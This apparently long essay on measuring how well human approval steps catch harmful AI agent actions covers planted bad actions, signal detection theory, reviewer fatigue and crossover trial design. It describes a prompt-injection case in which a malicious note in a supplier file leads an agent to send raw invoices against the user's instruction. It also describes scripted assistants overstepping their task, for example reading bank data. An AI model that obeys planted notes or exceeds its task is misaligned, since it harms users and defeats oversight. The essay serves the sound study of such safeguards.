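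Error information, such as the message that appears when a program crashes, had the largest value at 0.183. Details of how to implement the fix came second at 0.098, followed by a description of the expected behaviour at 0.057. This order makes sense because an error message often points to the faulty file, while the agent may be able to infer the expected behaviour. But the confidence intervals overlap, and the researchers treat the order as a trend rather than an established ranking. The values also describe only one agent, and a better one might find the faulty file without help.

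The paper also concludes that the facts people most often leave out aren't the ones that matter most, but its figures are inconsistent. In the text, 65% of the most incomplete real issues lacked the expected behaviour and 33% lacked error information, while a table reverses the two percentages. If the table is right, error information is both the most valuable and the most often missing.

Clariti learned to favour valuable questions that users could answer. It asked about error information in 26.4% of its questions, compared with 10.2% for GPT-5. The agent solved 36.8% of the issues with Clariti's questions and 35.6% with GPT-5's, a difference of three issues out of 250. But Clariti asked an average of 3.0 questions per issue, 41% fewer than GPT-5's 5.1.

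Whether the user can answer a question seems to matter at least as much as its topic. When the researchers trained Clariti without the reward for valuable topics, the agent solved 32.0% of the issues. Without the reward for answerable questions, it solved 24.4%, only five more issues than with no questions. Clariti still asked 2.5 questions per issue in that case. The researchers counted a question as answerable if the complete issue contained the answer, but real users may know more than they wrote down, or may have forgotten the answer by the time the agent asks.

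## Measuring an approval step by planting bad actions

An approval step can prevent harm only when the agent proposes something harmful, which it seldom does. In OpenAI's Codex snapshot, the automatic reviewer denied seven of the 720 actions that reached it. If those seven were the only bad ones, an evaluator would have to record about 10,000 prompts to see how reviewers handle 100 bad actions. The evaluator would also miss many of the bad actions that people approved, because the log doesn't mark them as bad.

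Evaluators therefore plant bad actions. They write an action, show it to the reviewer as if the agent had proposed it, and record the reviewer's decision. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar practice in airports. Many countries require a system called Threat Image Projection, which adds a picture of a gun or a bomb to the X-ray image of a real bag. Screeners who spot the threat learn at once that it was artificial, and those whose monthly score falls too low have to take extra training.

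A planted action must do no damage if the reviewer approves it. The evaluator can use a simulation with no real accounts, or change only the text shown in the approval prompt and not the command that will actually run. If the evaluator changes the text, it should name a folder or server that doesn't exist, in case someone copies the displayed command and runs it by hand.

The evaluator also has to decide which actions count as bad. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) reports that reviewers agreed only moderately on which of 125 agent actions were risky. Their Fleiss' kappa was 0.52, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If careful people disagree about an action, approving it isn't clearly a mistake. The evaluator can avoid this problem by planting only actions that several people have independently labelled bad, but the catch rate then covers only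 clear cases.

### Why harmless actions need a score too

A reviewer who refuses every action catches all the planted ones, so the evaluator needs to measure both the catch rate and the false-alarm rate (the share of harmless actions the reviewer refuses).

Signal detection theory, which psychologists apply to tasks such as baggage screening, turns these rates into two other numbers:

d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

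c = −½ × [z(catch rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so that z(50%) = 0 and z(84%) ≈ 1. Sensitivity, d′, measures how well the reviewer tells bad actions from harmless ones, and is 0 for a reviewer who decides by coin toss. The threshold, c, measures how suspicious an action must look before the reviewer refuses it. A reviewer with a high c refuses few actions, whether bad or harmless.

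Suppose one reviewer refuses 60% of bad actions and 5% of harmless ones, while another refuses 80% of bad actions and 20% of harmless ones (invented numbers). The second reviewer has a higher catch rate but lower sensitivity (1.7 versus 1.9), and catches more only by refusing more readily. The first could also catch more if told to be stricter.

### One dangerous command per tester

The largest planted-action trial of an approval step is Anthropic's study of Claude Code, published in August 2026. A research vendor hired 1,053 people for a coding study in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it.

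The testers stopped 143 of the commands (13.6%), and the automated check stopped 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic also reports how many commands only one of them stopped, and the remaining counts follow by subtraction.

| | Check stopped it | Check let it through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person stopped it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

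A company with neither safeguard would stop 143 more commands by adding the person. A company that already had the check would stop only six more by adding a person who reviewed every command, raising the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%.

The testers also did worst on the commands that the check missed, where they were needed most. They stopped only 5.2% of these, compared with 14.6% of the commands that the check caught. If the testers' errors were unrelated to the check's, they would have stopped about 16 of the 116 missed commands instead of six. Perhaps the commands that got past the check looked more ordinary.

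These figures may be less certain than you would expect from 1,053 trials, because Anthropic doesn't say how many different commands the testers saw. If there were only ten, most of the check's 116 misses could come from a single command that it missed every time.

Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed level. Fatigue probably explains part of the testers' decline, but someone who has seen 50 harmless commands also has good reason to expect the next one to be harmless. The decline could also come partly from which testers reached the later prompts. Anthropic doesn't mention assigning the planted prompt's position at random, and testers who got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest. An evaluator can rule this out by drawing the position at random before each session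 and keeping sessions short enough for everyone to reach it.

Like other recruits, the testers may have been more careful than real users, or less careful because they had nothing of their own at stake. Deleting files in a throwaway environment can even be reasonable to approve. *The Role of Cue Utilization and Cognitive Load*, a study of phishing emails, warns that a laboratory setting and knowledge of the study's aim both make participants more suspicious. Anthropic avoided the second problem by hiding the aim from its testers.

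Anthropic was also testing its own product, and it didn't say in its announcement who chose the commands. Commands like those the check's designers had in mind would favour the check. Some outside evidence suggests that the 89% isn't far off. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tried to get synthetic attacks past the check, which missed 12% at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. More importantly, Anthropic gave no false-alarm rate from the trial for the testers or the check, so nobody can calculate d′ for either.

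The 13.6% is also a catch rate and not an outcome. Since no command ran, the trial can't show how much damage the 910 approvals would have done, or whether the agent would have found another way to do the same thing after a refusal. (Harm in real sessions needs different evidence.)

### A simulated day with seven oversteps

Yan's study of a simulated day, also from August 2026, does score harmless actions. The 113 participants lived in the United States and didn't work in software. Their scripted assistant sorted an inbox, arranged a trip to the airport and tidied up afterwards. Eleven of its 18 actions were part of the job, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven went beyond the job and included reading the user's bank transactions and buying a $25 lounge pass.

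One group approved every action, another had an automated check, and a third wrote standing rules before the day began. For each of four kinds of action (spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private data), the third group chose whether the assistant could go ahead, had to ask first, or was forbidden to act.

| | Approve every action | Automated check first | Standing rules |
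|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent per person, including writing rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

After adjustment, standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than approving every action (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1 points) and 14.5 points less than the automated check (3.2 to 25.8). When Yan corrected for multiple comparisons, only the difference between standing rules and approving every action remained statistically significant.

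The rules did badly because most of them left the decision to a later prompt. Participants chose "ask me first" for 114 of the 140 rules, and then approved two thirds of the oversteps they were asked about. Of the 148 oversteps that went ahead in this group, participants had approved 133 at a prompt, and 15 ran automatically.

Yan assigned only some of the 35 people in the standing-rules group at random. After 100 submissions, Yan sent every new participant to that group because it was too small. People who take part later may differ from those who come first, so Yan repeated the analysis without the late arrivals. That left only 16 people with standing rules, but the gaps widened to 25.0 points (9.8 to 40.2) and 19.0 points (4.4 to 33.5). The late arrivals therefore can't be the reason the rules did worse.

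A script makes it much easier to measure what a checkpoint is worth, because the outcome without the checkpoint is known by construction. The evaluator doesn't need a second arm, branching or a placebo. Without review, all 18 actions would have gone ahead, including 7 oversteps and 11 required actions. In the group asked to approve each action, an average of 2.8 oversteps and 10.4 required actions went ahead. The approval step therefore stopped 4.2 oversteps per person, but it also blocked about 0.6 of a required action and took 142 seconds. The outcome without a reviewer is also known for the Claude Code trial, where all 1,053 commands would have gone through.

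The drawback is that a scripted assistant can't try again after a refusal or act more carefully when it expects a review. The study therefore measures how many actions people stopped, but not what would have happened by the end of the day with a real agent.

An overstep also isn't always harmful. Thirty of the 34 people who reviewed everything let the assistant phone the airport to confirm the flight, which the user hadn't requested but might well have welcomed. Excluding that call lowers the share of oversteps this group approved from 40% to 32%. Other approvals are harder to excuse. Before the simulated day, participants said which kinds of action they would never allow. In the standing-rules group, 56 prompts were for actions that the same person had ruled out, and people approved 24 of them.

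### When bad actions are rare

Yan's participants let through 40% of the oversteps, while the coding testers let through 86% of the dangerous commands. The most obvious difference between the studies is how often something bad came up. Yan's participants saw a bad action seven times in 18, and the coding testers saw one per session, some of them after more than 50 other prompts.

Psychologists call the tendency to miss rare targets the low-prevalence effect. In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications in which people searched images for targets such as weapons or tumours. Each compared targets that appeared in 1–30% of the images with targets that appeared in about half. When targets were rare, people raised their threshold for reporting one by a large amount (a standardised effect of 1.80, 95% interval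 1.46 to 2.14), so they missed more targets and raised fewer false alarms. Their sensitivity, meaning their ability to tell whether a target was present, hardly changed (0.13, −0.11 to 0.37).

A shift of this kind could explain the whole gap between the two approval studies. The people who reviewed every action for Yan refused 59.6% of oversteps and 5.9% of required actions, which gives a d′ of 1.8. The coding testers stopped only 13.6% of dangerous commands. If they refused just 0.2% of harmless ones, they had the same sensitivity but a much higher threshold for refusing. If they refused 5%, their d′ was only about 0.5, and they could barely tell dangerous commands from harmless ones. We can't tell which is closer to the truth without the testers' false-alarm rate, which is missing from the trial.

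The early prompts are evidence against rarity as the main cause. The testers stopped only about 17% of bad commands even near the start of a session, before they could have learned from the session that such commands were rare. That rate is still more than 40 points below the rate for Yan's participants. Rarity could explain the gap only if the testers already expected harmless prompts, as people who use coding agents at work may well do.

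It is also uncertain how far results from image searches apply to permission prompts. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when people learned after every image whether they had been right, but someone who approves a command usually learns only that nothing seemed to go wrong. In some sorting tasks without feedback, people do the opposite and count more things as bad when bad things become rare. Smaller studies also tended to report larger effects, so the 1.80 may be too high.

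Planting bad actions makes them more common, which creates a problem for the method because of the low-prevalence effect. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment in which 290 people sorted images of white blood cells on a crowdsourcing app. A third of the images were test items, and people learned the right answer after each one. Of the other images, 20% showed cancerous cells. When 20% of the test items were cancerous too, people missed 35–40% of the cancerous cells in the other images. When half of the test items were cancerous, they missed fewer and raised more false alarms, even though the share of cancerous cells in the other images was still 20%.

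Becker and colleagues saw something similar when 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls. The T appeared in 10% of 250 displays. Adding 50 planted displays that all contained a T, with feedback, helped students find more of the other Ts. But when people looked for two different letters, they mainly got better at finding the one that appeared more often in the planted displays. Planted deletions might therefore make reviewers better at noticing deletions but do little to help them notice leaked passwords.

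An evaluator who plants many bad actions will therefore tend to overestimate what the approval step catches in ordinary use. Planting only one per person, as in the Claude Code trial, avoids most of this but requires many more people. The trial needed 1,053 testers to get 1,053 decisions on bad actions, while 34 of Yan's participants produced 238. A compromise that needs fewer people is to plant at two or three different rates and see how quickly the catch rate falls as bad actions become rarer. The problem disappears if a company intends to keep planting permanently, as airports do, because the planted actions are then part of the checkpoint the evaluator is measuring.

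Adding reviewers doesn't reliably make up for a high threshold. Epping and colleagues also reanalysed a laboratory experiment in which only 10% of the cells were cancerous. The average student missed 51% of the cancerous cells, and a majority vote of seven students missed even more. Voting cancels out errors that differ from person to person, but these students were all reluctant to say "cancerous".

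### What the prompt shows

Yan's participants read plain descriptions such as "Read your private messages", but the coding testers had to recognise the danger in a command, which can be difficult. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging or exposing files. In 31 of them, the user had approved a prompt that showed the command but not its effect. For example, "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code is in that file.

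*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) kept the share of bad actions constant and varied what the reviewer could see. In one scenario, the user tells the agent to send an auditor only summary totals. A malicious note in a supplier's file gets the agent to copy the raw invoices into a report, which the agent then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient is right and the file name is unremarkable, so the request looks fine to anyone who doesn't know what went into the file.

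They showed such requests to 80 unpaid volunteers, 20 for each of four approval screens. Each volunteer judged six unsafe and six legitimate requests, for 960 decisions in total. The first screen gave a short description of the action, and the second added its exact details, such as the file and the recipient. The third also showed the user's original instruction and a log of everything the agent had done. The fourth contained the same facts as the third but picked out the relevant steps and stated their combined effect, for instance that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows. The volunteer still had to judge whether that effect broke the user's instruction.

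The last two columns are calculated from the approval rates.

| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 s | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 s | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| Instruction and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 s | 1.6 | 0.3 |
| Combined consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 s | 1.8 | 0.2 |

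Participants who saw the consequence approved fewer than half as many unsafe requests as those who saw a short description. This was partly because they were more willing to refuse in general, but the extra information also helped them tell unsafe requests from legitimate ones. If people with the short description had only lowered their threshold to 0.2, they would have approved about 33% of unsafe requests and just 79% of legitimate ones.

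Most of the improvement came from giving participants the facts. The consequence screen contained the same facts as the full log, and its adjusted rate of unsafe approvals was 7.9 percentage points lower (95% interval from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher). Its rate of legitimate approvals was 1.7 points lower (95% interval from 10.9 points lower to 7.5 points higher). With 20 people per screen, the study was too small to determine whether arranging the evidence helps. In scenarios where the violation depended on a chain of several steps, participants approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each screen.

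Half of the requests were unsafe, and Hossain and colleagues warn that professional reviewers who rarely see a violation may behave differently. Participants also took about twice as long to judge the longer screens as the short description. People might accept that for 12 requests in a study but skim when there are hundreds, which would shrink the benefit.

The catch rate also depends on whether the planted problem leaves a visible sign. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people did programming tasks with a coding agent that produced correct code, code with a hidden defect, or code that visibly failed its tests. Participants readily identified the visible failures but often missed the hidden defects while feeling highly confident. They were reviewing finished code, not approving actions, but an evaluator could similarly make an approval step look good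 or bad by choosing which kind of problem to plant.

### Different people doing a different job

Differences between the participants probably don't explain the gap between 40% and 86%. A chart caption in Anthropic's announcement describes its testers as "paid developers", who should understand a dangerous command better than most people but may not pay close attention to it. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% also said they often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices did this more often than the others. Perhaps the heaviest users of agents have both heard of more incidents and grown more used to approving.

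The participants' jobs differed more. The coding testers were programming, and each prompt interrupted their work. Yan's participants' only task was to supervise, and they were told to treat the assistant like a new employee.

The participants had also been given a strong hint, because just before the simulated day they answered eight questions about what an assistant should be allowed to do. Five of these described an assistant doing something the user hadn't requested, such as looking through bank accounts or posting publicly. The five covered every overstep in the script except the call to the airport, which 88% of people approved when they reviewed every action. The call was also free and fairly harmless, so the missing hint may not be why so many people approved it. An evaluator could test this by asking half of the participants the questions after the simulated day instead.

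An experiment that separates these explanations would show everyone the same bad action at the same point, say the fortieth prompt, and vary three other conditions. For half of the participants, a third of the earlier prompts would be bad, and for the other half none would. Half would see the raw command, and half would see a plain statement of its effect. Half would only supervise, and half would also have their own work to finish. Combining these conditions gives eight groups, and the evaluator can assign people to them at random. Recruiting both developers and other people doubles that to 16, although the evaluator can't randomly assign who is a developer.

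Everyone would also judge harmless prompts, to help tell the explanations apart. If rarity is the cause, people who have already met bad actions will catch the planted one more often but will also refuse more harmless prompts, so c will fall and d′ will stay about the same. If the wording is the cause, the plain statement should raise d′.

To separate tiredness from learning that bad actions are rare, the evaluator could give some participants a break just before the fortieth prompt. They would still remember 39 harmless commands, so if the break restores their catch rate, attention was the problem. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason to expect a break to help, at least in image searches.

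Until someone runs such an experiment, wording and task look like better explanations than rarity alone. The coding testers missed most of the dangerous commands from the start, and in Hossain and colleagues' study, changing only the screen moved unsafe approvals by 31 points.

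## Using the same reviewers in both conditions

Hossain and colleagues showed each approval screen to 20 different people, so part of the gap between two screens may come from differences between the reviewers. For example, one reviewer might refuse anything unfamiliar while another approves almost everything. If every reviewer works in both conditions, the evaluator can compare each person with themselves, which largely cancels out such habits.

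Using the same reviewers in both conditions helps when an evaluator compares two versions of a checkpoint. It also helps when comparing a checkpoint with no checkpoint if branching is inadequate, for example because prompts change how carefully people write their instructions.

### The two-period crossover trial

Medical researchers call this design a crossover trial. They randomly assign half of the patients to take treatment A and then B, and the other half to take B and then A. The trial needs both orders because patients may get better or worse over time whatever they take. Koner (2024) explains in *Statistical Methods for Crossover Trials* that the design suits treatments that relieve a condition without curing it, such as those for asthma and migraine.

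Suppose developers work with an agent for two sessions, one with an approval step and one without. Their score is the percentage of tasks that end well.

| Order (invented scores) | First session | Second session | With minus without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint first | 80 (with) | 74 (without) | 6 |
| Checkpoint second | 70 (without) | 84 (with) | 14 |

The checkpoint's effect is the average of the two differences:

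(6 + 14) / 2 = 10.

The differences are unequal because people did better in the second session, perhaps because they had got used to the agent. This change over time is the period effect, and its size is

(14 − 6) / 2 = 4.

The order effect lowers one difference by 4 points and raises the other by 4, so it cancels out in the average. An evaluator who gave everyone the checkpoint first would have reported an effect of 6.

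A crossover trial also needs fewer people than a parallel trial, in which each person works in only one condition. Let ρ be the correlation between a person's scores in the two conditions. Shi and Ye (2024), in *Behavioral Carry-Over Effect and Power Consideration in Crossover Trials*, show that if scores vary equally in both conditions and nothing carries over, the crossover trial needs only

(1 − ρ) / 2

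times as many people. The division by 2 reflects the two scores that each person supplies. The factor 1 − ρ appears because subtracting one score from the other removes what they have in common. If ρ is 0.6, 40 people can replace 200.

But those 40 people work 80 sessions, so an evaluator who pays by the session saves 60% rather than 80%. If ρ is 0, the crossover trial needs fewer people but the same total working time.

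### When one session affects the next

Carryover is an effect of an earlier condition that is still present when the evaluator measures a later one. For example, approval prompts may teach developers which commands are dangerous, and they may keep looking out for these after the prompts have gone. If this raises their score in the next session by c points, the difference in the "checkpoint first" group shrinks to 6 − c, and the estimate becomes

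((6 − c) + 14) / 2 = 10 − c/2.

With c = 4, that group scores 80 and then 78, and the checkpoint appears to be worth 8 points instead of 10.

Tiredness has the opposite effect. If a session full of prompts leaves people so tired that they score 6 points lower in the next one, c is −6 and the estimate rises to 13. The evaluator would then mistake the effect of tiredness caused by the checkpoint for part of the checkpoint's benefit.

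Working without the checkpoint can affect the next session too. If both conditions carry over equally, the bias cancels out, and many researchers rely on this when they alternate the order. But Ho and Min (2025) point out in *Causal Inference in Counterbalanced Within-Subjects Designs* that nobody can verify beforehand that the two carryovers are equal. In their example, a trial tests an opioid painkiller against a placebo. Patients who take the drug first go through withdrawal during the placebo period, while those who take the placebo first do not. If the withdrawal is bad enough, an effective painkiller can appear to increase pain.

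We can't tell from the scores alone whether there is carryover. The averages 80, 78, 70 and 84 fit a carryover of 4 points, but they also fit the checkpoint adding 10 points in the first session and 6 in the second, in which case the estimated average effect of 8 is correct. The same scores would also appear if the "checkpoint first" group happened to contain slightly better developers. More participants would make that last explanation less likely but wouldn't help distinguish between the other two.

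Shi and Ye calculate that with ρ = 0.5, a crossover trial is better at detecting a benefit than a parallel trial of the same size, as long as carryover hides less than half of the benefit. But any carryover that hides part of the benefit still makes the estimate too small, which is a problem for an evaluator who has to weigh the size of the benefit against the burden of interruptions.

### The test that made carryover worse

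In 1965, the statistician James Grizzle proposed a two-stage procedure. The researcher first adds each person's two scores and compares the totals of the two groups. In the original example, both groups total 154, but with a carryover of 4 points the "checkpoint first" group totals 158. If the totals differ significantly, the researcher discards the second period and compares only the first-period scores, as in a parallel trial. Otherwise, the researcher uses both periods.

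Medical textbooks recommended this procedure for years. In *Testing Times*, Senn (2020) recalls that the pharmaceutical company he joined in 1987 had a program that ran it automatically. In 1989, Peter Freeman showed that the procedure far too often finds treatment effects that don't exist, even when there is no carryover.

Senn illustrates this with 1,000 simulated trials of 24 patients each, in which the treatments were equally good and nothing carried over. A test at the usual 5% level should produce about 50 false positives. Using both periods produced 50 and using only the first produced 53, but the two-stage procedure produced 91. Its test for carryover was significant in 99 trials, and in 48 of these its test for a treatment effect was significant too.

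The test compares totals from different people, so when nothing carries over, the totals differ mainly because chance put patients who would have done better anyway in one group. This imbalance doesn't affect a comparison of each patient with themselves, but it distorts the first-period comparison, which the procedure switches to when the test finds a difference. The test also easily misses real carryover because differences between people hide it, so passing the test is only weak evidence that nothing carried over.

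The procedure remains unreliable in longer trials. Kabaila and Vicendese (2011), in *The Performance of a Two-Stage Analysis of ABAB/BABA Crossover Trials*, studied trials with four periods, where researchers can test for carryover within each person. The procedure's 95% confidence intervals contained the true effect as little as 47% of the time, depending on the size of the carryover, and adding participants did not raise this minimum. In *Viewpoint*, Senn (2022) reported still encountering the two-stage procedure more than 30 years after Freeman's paper.

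Freeman preferred a Bayesian analysis by Andy Grieve. In a reply to Senn's 2020 article, Grieve concedes that the analysis has a major flaw, because it treats the sizes of the carryover and the treatment effect as unrelated. Grieve thinks a drug's carryover is extremely unlikely to exceed its effect.

An evaluator can't assume that a checkpoint with little effect also has little carryover. The supervisor at the invented desk C, for example, prevents no loss but may still be exhausted after reading 1,000 proposals.

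Senn concludes in *The controversy over the AB/BA design* that the only defence is an adequate washout, a gap long enough for the effect of the first treatment to disappear.

### What a crossover report should contain

CONSORT is a checklist that many medical journals require for reports of randomised trials. Dwan, Li and colleagues (2019), in *CONSORT 2010 statement*, adapted 14 of the checklist's 25 items for crossover trials. They ask researchers to name the design in the title, explain why it suits the problem, give the length of each period and of the washout, and justify the assumption that carryover is negligible. They advise against testing for carryover, but ask researchers who test anyway and then drop the second period to report doing so.

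The analysis and the sample size calculation should both use differences within each person. Dwan and colleagues also want the results reported for each condition in each period (the four scores in the example above) and, ideally, the correlation ρ. An evaluator planning a similar trial needs ρ to work out how many people to recruit.

They ask for the number of dropouts in each order and period, with reasons. This matters for checkpoints because reviewers who find the prompts unbearable may not return for the second session. If only the more tolerant reviewers remain, the checkpoint will look better than it would in a company where everyone has to use it.

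If a team shares one agent and one set of permissions, its members can't switch conditions separately, so the evaluator has to randomise the order of conditions for each team. *Reporting of cluster randomised crossover trials* (2025) is a guideline for this design.

### An agent can start afresh but a reviewer can't

Restoring an agent's saved state completely also removes any carryover, but a reviewer remembers tasks, learns from them and gets tired.

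To keep memory out of the comparison, the evaluator can give each reviewer different tasks in the two sessions. With 40 tasks and four randomly assigned groups, no reviewer sees the same task twice:

| Group | First session | Second session |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tasks 1–20 with checkpoint | Tasks 21–40 without |
| 2 | Tasks 1–20 without | Tasks 21–40 with checkpoint |
| 3 | Tasks 21–40 with checkpoint | Tasks 1–20 without |
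| 4 | Tasks 21–40 without | Tasks 1–20 with checkpoint |

Every task appears equally often in each condition and each session. If the evaluator used only groups 1 and 4, tasks 1–20 would always come with the checkpoint, and if those tasks were easier, the checkpoint would look better than it is. With only groups 1 and 2, the evaluator could estimate the checkpoint's effect fairly, but couldn't tell whether scores fell in the second session because people were tired or because tasks 21–40 were harder. The two sets of tasks also shouldn't share a trick, because a reviewer who finds a malicious note hidden in one supplier's invoice will look for the same note in the next invoice.

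Learning is harder to deal with. Practice before the first session reduces ordinary improvement, but it can't remove what reviewers learn from the checkpoint itself, and a washout period doesn't make them forget a skill. A surprise also works only once, so anyone in Anthropic's trial who learned of the planted command could hardly have served in a second condition.

Habits can also outlast a washout. Shi and Ye discuss an HIV prevention trial in which 247 girls and young women used either a monthly vaginal ring or daily pills for six months and then switched. The ring needs no attention for a month, so those who started with it may have found daily pills especially burdensome. A reviewer who has just spent a week without prompts may likewise resent them and click through without reading.

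| Order in the HIV trial | High use in first period | High use in second period |
|---|---|---|
| Ring first | 55.6% (ring) | 44.4% (pills) |
| Pills first | 48.0% (pills) | 52.8% (ring) |

The ring's advantage was 7.6 points in the first period and 8.4 in the second, so Shi and Ye think carryover is unlikely to have changed the result much. Ho and Min also suggest comparing the two periods, but warn that the results can agree by chance or because biases offset each other. This comparison is Grizzle's test in another form, since the gap between the two advantages always equals the gap between the groups' totals. An evaluator can treat it as a warning sign but shouldn't use it to choose the analysis.

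Ho and Min's alternative is to randomise again before the second session, so that some people stay in the same condition. In the example with a carryover of 4 points, people who worked without the checkpoint twice would score 70 and then 74. Those who had it only in the first session would score 78 in the second, and the difference between 78 and 74 is the carryover. But this compares different people, so it needs a much larger sample, and those who stay in one condition can't be compared with themselves in the other. If an evaluator expects the checkpoint to teach people a lasting skill, a parallel trial is the safer choice.

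### Two sessions, 28 days apart

In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026) used a crossover trial to test whether an AI assistant helps people recognise arthritis in knee X-rays. They enrolled 68 Hungarian high-school students without medical training, who were to judge the same 50 X-rays twice, 28 days apart, once with a deliberately imperfect assistant and once without it. They randomly assigned 34 students to start with the assistant and 34 to start without it. Ten students from the first group and seven from the second missed the second session, leaving 51 for the analysis.

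The assistant raised accuracy from 60.4% to 65.3% (p = 0.002), according to the labels in the public database that supplied the X-rays. Baltay and colleagues then had one radiologist and two trainees grade the images independently, and this panel found 23 of the 50 images indeterminate. On the other 27, accuracy rose only from 78.4% to 80.8%, which could be chance (p = 0.178).

Most of the original gain came from the images that the panel couldn't classify. The panel's members often disagreed with each other, so their labels aren't necessarily right. The crossover design removed differences between students, but the result still depended on who decided what counted as an error. An evaluator of an approval step faces the same problem with any action that careful people would label differently.

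The students did worse in the second session, according to the panel's labels, and correcting for this changed the assistant's estimated effect only slightly. Baltay and colleagues found no statistically detectable carryover (p = 0.554), but a test on 51 people is weak evidence that there was none. They did not use the test to decide which data to keep, so they avoided Freeman's problem.

The study's best safeguard was to record each student's judgement just before showing the assistant's answer. Measured against the database labels, 60.4% of these first judgements were correct, the same as in the session without the assistant. Seeing the answer led students to correct 184 wrong judgements and abandon 59 right ones, which raised accuracy by 4.9 percentage points. The order of the sessions and the 28-day gap between them can't explain this gain, because students gave their judgements before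 and after seeing the answer in the same session.

Evaluators could test approval screens in a similar way by asking reviewers to decide from the short description, then revealing the combined consequence and asking again. However, reviewers who must decide first may think harder than those who see the full screen at once.

Reusing the X-rays was reasonable, since few students will remember one knee among 50 after four weeks. A refund request with a name and a story is easier to remember, so someone evaluating a refund desk should use different tasks in each condition.

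Software researchers often run crossover trials with much less care. In *Crossover Designs in Software Engineering Experiments*, Frattini, Fucci and Vegas (2024) reviewed 67 such experiments, with a median of 21 participants. They checked how each analysis handled four problems: practice or exhaustion, the order of the conditions, carryover, and differences between people. The experimenters dealt properly with only 29.5% of these problems and ignored 47%. Every paper reviewed cited guidelines for analysing such experiments, so the wider field may well do worse.

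Only two of the experiments included carryover in the statistical model, but a two-period trial can't separate carryover from a changing effect anyway. It is more worrying that only three had a washout. One washout lasted 30 minutes, another lasted a day, and the third paper didn't report the length. Half an hour may be enough for a tired reviewer to recover, but it won't undo anything the reviewer has learned.

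### When more prompts make the agent less safe

Fatigue can be part of what the evaluator wants to measure. If prompts tire a reviewer during the session with the checkpoint, any resulting mistakes in that session are part of the checkpoint's effect. Tiredness is carryover only if it lasts into the session without the checkpoint. Each session therefore has to be long enough for reviewers to get as tired as they would at work, and the gap between sessions has to be long enough for them to recover.

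*Oversight Has a Capacity* models what fatigue could do. Software gives each action a risk score, lets low-scoring actions go ahead and sends the rest to a reviewer. The chance that the reviewer catches a dangerous action is

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C)).

Here ℓ is the number of actions the reviewer has handled, and C is the number they can handle before getting tired. With C = 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action up to the 25th review, 60% at the 45th and 20% from the 65th onwards.

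The simulation uses 125 actions. A dangerous one gets through if its risk score is too low or if the reviewer misses it.

| Reviewer's capacity C | Safest share of actions to review | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the reviewer sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In each case, safety peaks when the reviewer sees some but not all of the actions. This result comes from a model, with no human reviewers. The model assumes the shape of the fatigue curve, and the paper says the peak still needs to be tested in a human study.

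Fatigue alone wouldn't produce the peak. In this model, even an exhausted reviewer catches one dangerous action in five, which is better than letting them all through. Sending fewer actions to the reviewer helps only if the software can identify which ones are probably harmless.

Suppose 10 of 100 actions are dangerous and C is 25 (invented numbers). If the software picks 25 actions that include all the dangerous ones, the reviewer catches all 10. If the reviewer sees all 100 actions, with the dangerous ones spread evenly among them, they catch between five and six. If the software picks 25 at random, only two or three dangerous actions reach the reviewer. A company with a poor automated check could therefore make its agent less safe by cutting the number of prompts.

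The safest shares of 64% to 72% don't indicate what share would be safest in a real product. The author labelled 83 of the 125 actions as needing approval or blocking, a far higher share than a reviewer normally sees. In the model, the reviewer never takes a break and makes no mistakes when fresh, whereas Anthropic's testers missed most dangerous commands from the start and even more after 50 prompts.

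A crossover trial could replace the assumed curve with a measured one. Each reviewer would handle 40 prompts on one day and 200 on another. The order of the two days would be random, the tasks would differ, and there would be at least one night in between. On both days, the evaluator would plant one bad action at a random position in every 20 prompts. Because the share of bad actions would be the same, a lower catch rate on the busy day couldn't be due to bad actions being rarer.

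## Weighing severity, frequency and cost

To turn a catch rate into a value, an evaluator also needs to know how often bad actions occur, how much damage they do and what the stops cost. Per task,

net value = b × c × r × L − F − K.

Here b is the base rate, the share of tasks in real use where the agent proposes a bad action, and c is the catch rate. r is the share of catches that improve the outcome, and L is the mean loss avoided in those cases. F is the average loss per task from false alarms, and K is the interruption cost per task.

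Counting each refund as a task, the three invented refund desks compare like this:

| Desk (invented) | b | c | r | L | F | K | Net value per refund |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
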